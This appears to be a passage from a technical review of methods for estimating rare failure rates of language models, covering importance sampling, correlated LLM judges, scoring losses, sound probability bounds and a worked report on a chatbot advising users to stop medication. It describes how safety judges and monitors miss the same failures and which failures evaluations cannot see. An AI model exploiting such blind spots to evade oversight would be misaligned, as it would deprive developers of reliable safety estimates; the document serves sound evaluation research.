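A method can be tested on events common enough to count. Wu and Hilton's reference sample of about 4.3 billion inputs is the largest used for this purpose in the studies described here, but the rarest tokens still appear too few times to give a precise reference rate. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion should appear about four times, so its reference rate has a relative error of 48%. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the error is about 5%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS's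 lead over the best earlier method shrank.

Success on fairly common events doesn't guarantee success on rare ones. Yang and colleagues tested the method of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly regenerates the endings of responses, on events with known rates. It was accurate for the more common events but found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000, despite having 38% more computing than their own method. (Dorman and colleagues had used it for scores that change gradually, so this does not show that their published estimates were wrong.)

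Artificial events can have reference rates that are both tiny and precise. To find the probability that a model writes the token *v* somewhere in its output, Yang and colleagues generated ordinary outputs and averaged

Σ P(*v* comes next, given the output so far)

where the sum covers every position before *v* first appears. Each output contributes to the average even if it never contains *v*. For the rarest events in 50-token outputs, the relative error of the reference rate was about 0.7%. Counting appearances of a one-in-a-billion token would take about 100 billion outputs to reach even 10%.

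Evaluators could plant a similar event in long sessions, though none of these studies tried it. For example, if the user has mentioned a certain subject, a program could have one chance per session, after turn 100, to insert a harmless code phrase into the chatbot's reply, with probability 1 in 1,000. If 1% of sessions meet these conditions, the true rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions. Ten thousand ordinary sessions would measure that 1% with a relative error of about 10%, so the evaluator would know the planted event's approximate rate before testing a splitting method on it. Even if the method estimated that rate well, it might do worse on real failures, which might not give as clear a warning.

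### Agreement between methods

Importance sampling depends on an altered model, while the Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues depends on a progress score, so the two methods can go wrong in different ways. If their estimates differ by more than sampling error would explain, at least one estimate is wrong.

Agreement between two estimates is less informative, because both could be too low for the same reason. For example, an altered model that refuses less often and a progress score based on visible escalation could both miss failures that arise in calm conversations.

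A shared judge causes the same problem even when the sampling is perfect. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 sessions and the judge catches 30% of failures, both methods will estimate about 3 per 100,000, assuming no false alarms. If both methods use a user simulator that never plays a distressed user, both will miss the failures that only distressed users encounter. Larger samples bring the two estimates closer together but don't correct these errors.

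Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and measured the average correlation *ρ* between their errors. They calculated the equivalent number of independent judges as

*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.21, this gives about 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not make the errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

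*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one item in the whole test. Combining strong and weak models may help somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Neither study measured how often judges miss the same failure in a long transcript.

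### Comparison with traffic after release

Checking a forecast against real traffic tests the simulated users and the artificial setting as well as the sampling method. Large underestimates show up quickly. If the forecast was 1 failure per 100,000 sessions and the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the first 100,000 reviewed sessions should contain about ten failures instead of one. Overestimates take longer to detect, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions without a failure.

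The comparison can't reveal the kinds of failure that the judge misses if the same judge grades both sets of sessions, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. It also can't show whether a forecast holds for long sessions unless the evaluator reports them separately, which OpenAI did not do.

### Scoring errors across many orders of magnitude

Evaluators comparing methods on events with known rates often score errors by squared relative error, which penalizes underestimates very lightly. Even an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In an example from Yang and colleagues, their method did worst on one very rare token, usually estimating far too low a rate. Squared relative error made that token look like the method's greatest improvement over plain sampling.

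Scores based on the logarithm of the estimate penalize a tenfold error equally however rare the failure is, but they become infinite when the estimate is zero. The Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used also becomes infinite at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. This adjustment required knowing the true rates.

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss of Parulekar and Liu needs no such adjustment. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

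*B*(*p*, *p̂*) = ∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, with *t* running from *p* to *p̂*

The integral adds up the distance from the true rate at every point between *p* and *p̂*. Points closer to zero count more, and the exponent *α* controls how much more. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite by keeping *t* + *ε* above zero when *t* is zero. To score a set of events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by *p*^(*α*−2) and take the average, so that a tenfold error adds about the same amount to the score whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

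At *α* = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give nearly the same weighted loss, about 3.0 for a factor of ten. At *α* = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when *ε* = 0, overestimating by a factor of ten gives a loss of 1.4 and underestimating by a factor of ten gives 6.7. For any *α*, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true rate.

The table shows how the choice of *α* reversed the ranking of GA-AMLS and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). QLD is Wu and Hilton's method of extrapolating from internal activity, and it tends to overestimate.

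| Average loss (lower is better) | QLD, *α* = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, *α* = 1.5 | QLD, *α* = 2 | GA-AMLS, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two-layer model | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four-layer model | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

A few severe underestimates can dominate these averages. Hexadecimal inputs, one of the eight kinds tested, account for more than 90% of GA-AMLS's loss on the two-layer model at *α* = 2. The constant *ε* also strongly affects the loss of methods that often return zero. With the values used here, a zero estimate for a one-in-100-million event has a loss of about 100 at *α* = 1.5 and about 30,000 at *α* = 2.

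Yang and colleagues used a different score, the quantile log error, for their importance sampling method, Iterative Unalignment. They repeated each estimate many times, measured how many orders of magnitude separated it from the true rate, and took the 95th percentile:

*E*₀.₉₅ = 95th percentile of |log₁₀(*p̂*/*p*)|

An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so the score is infinite if more than 5% of estimates are zero.

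With 128 samples per estimate, the average score was about 1.2 for GPT-2 Small on events with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. Since 10^1.2 is about 16, an event with this score and a true rate of 1 in 100 million would get an estimate between about 1 in 1.6 billion and 1 in 6 million in 95% of attempts. The other 5% could be wrong by any amount. Plain sampling with 128 outputs would almost always return zero. Still, an error of 1.2 is large for a range this narrow, because someone who knew the range and always guessed 1 in 100 million would never be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

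The score can also be low even when the proposal misses a failure. In the file-deletion example, it would be only about 0.7, which corresponds to the fivefold underestimate.

### A lower limit that needs no confidence level

Every estimate so far could be too high or too low by chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower limit on a model's failure probability that is certain to hold, given the definition of failure.

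The model's possible responses to one prompt form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. A search extends the partial response with the highest score. The score combines the partial response's probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful responses. When a partial response meets the definition of harm, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The definition must ensure that every continuation of a harmful partial response also counts as harmful.

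The total cannot exceed the true failure probability, because each branch is counted only once and unexplored branches could only add to the total. With a poor guide, this lower limit is less useful but still valid. The search also produces the harmful responses themselves.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search found a lower limit of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful response. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its lower limit was zero.

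Nazeri and colleagues still had to rely on plain sampling for the upper limit, which was 5.2% after about 70 responses with no failures. The true rate could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 1 in 20, a range of more than 100,000-fold. Bringing the upper limit down to the lower one would take nearly 9 million responses without a failure. As *BEAVER* points out, a lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

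BEAVER's own method also searches the tree, but it calculates an upper limit by assuming that every unexplored branch fails. For one model asked to continue toxic prompts, the average lower and upper limits on the failure probability were 9% and 32%. Proving a rate below 1 in 100,000 this way would require exploring branches that hold at least 99.999% of the probability, and the number of branches grows rapidly with response length. BEAVER's responses had at most 32 tokens, and those in the Nazeri experiments had at most 128.

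An evaluator could apply either method to the next reply after a long logged prefix, though neither study did so. For a whole session, the search would also have to cover the simulated user's messages. Any one 100-turn transcript is so improbable that adding up the probabilities of individual transcripts would usually give a lower limit close to zero.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new chatbot will tell a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. The developer runs 260,000 conversations with a user simulator and oversamples the longer ones. A judge flags possible failures, and clinicians read every flagged conversation. The share of real use at each conversation length comes from last month's logs, which contain no conversation longer than 300 turns. Rates and limits in the table are per 100,000 sessions.

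| Turns | Share of real sessions | Sessions run | Confirmed failures | Rate | 95% interval | Upper limit used in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 94% | 200,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 21 to 100 | 5% | 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 to 23 | 24.6 |
| 101 to 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 80 | 35 to 158 | 165 |

Multiplying each rate by its share gives the overall estimate:

0.94 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 80 = 2.2 failures per 100,000 sessions

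To get a combined upper limit with 95% confidence, the developer divides the 5% risk of error equally among the three strata. Each limit in the last column has at most a 1.67% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same approach to control risk across several candidate prompts for a judge. Weighting the three limits by their strata's shares and adding them gives a combined limit of 6.5 per 100,000. This limit is cautious because the three rates are unlikely to all be near their limits at once.

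The clinicians removed the judge's false alarms but never saw the failures it missed. Suppose earlier tests showed that the judge detects 80% of failures in sessions of up to 100 turns and 50% in longer ones. Dividing each rate and limit by the detection rate for that session length raises the overall estimate to 3.4 and the upper limit to 9.4.

| Failures per 100,000 sessions | Estimate | Upper limit |
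|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures only | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Corrected for failures the judge missed | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected, with the longest stratum at 2% of sessions | 5.0 | 12.6 |

The estimate rises by almost half in the last row, where the share of sessions longer than 100 turns doubles and the share of the shortest sessions falls to 93%.

The correction treats the judge's percentages as exact. If the 50% came from catching 20 of 40 known failures, the true figure could be as low as 34%, which would raise the upper limit in the second row from 9.4 to about 11.

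Sessions longer than any tested could matter more. Suppose that after release, 1 session in 5,000 runs past 300 turns. The tests give no direct evidence about these sessions, so without further assumptions their failure rate could be as high as 100%. At that rate, they would raise the upper limit by 20 failures per 100,000 sessions, to about 29. A 100% failure rate is an extreme assumption, but a lower figure would need evidence from longer sessions or a stated reason to expect them to fail at the same rate as the tested ones.

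The developer's report should therefore give the following information with the result:

- The denominator is sessions, not turns or users.
- The target distribution is last month's mix of session lengths, with at most 300 turns per session.
- The judge catches an estimated 80% of failures in sessions of up to 100 turns and 50% in longer ones, with the number of known failures used to measure each figure. Clinicians checked every flag.
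- One named user simulator wrote all the users' messages. The report should say how its behavior compared with that of real users, especially late in a conversation.
- The longest session tested had 300 turns.
- Some failures could not have appeared. These include harm that builds up over several separate conversations, and failures that depend on file attachments or on kinds of users the simulator can't imitate.
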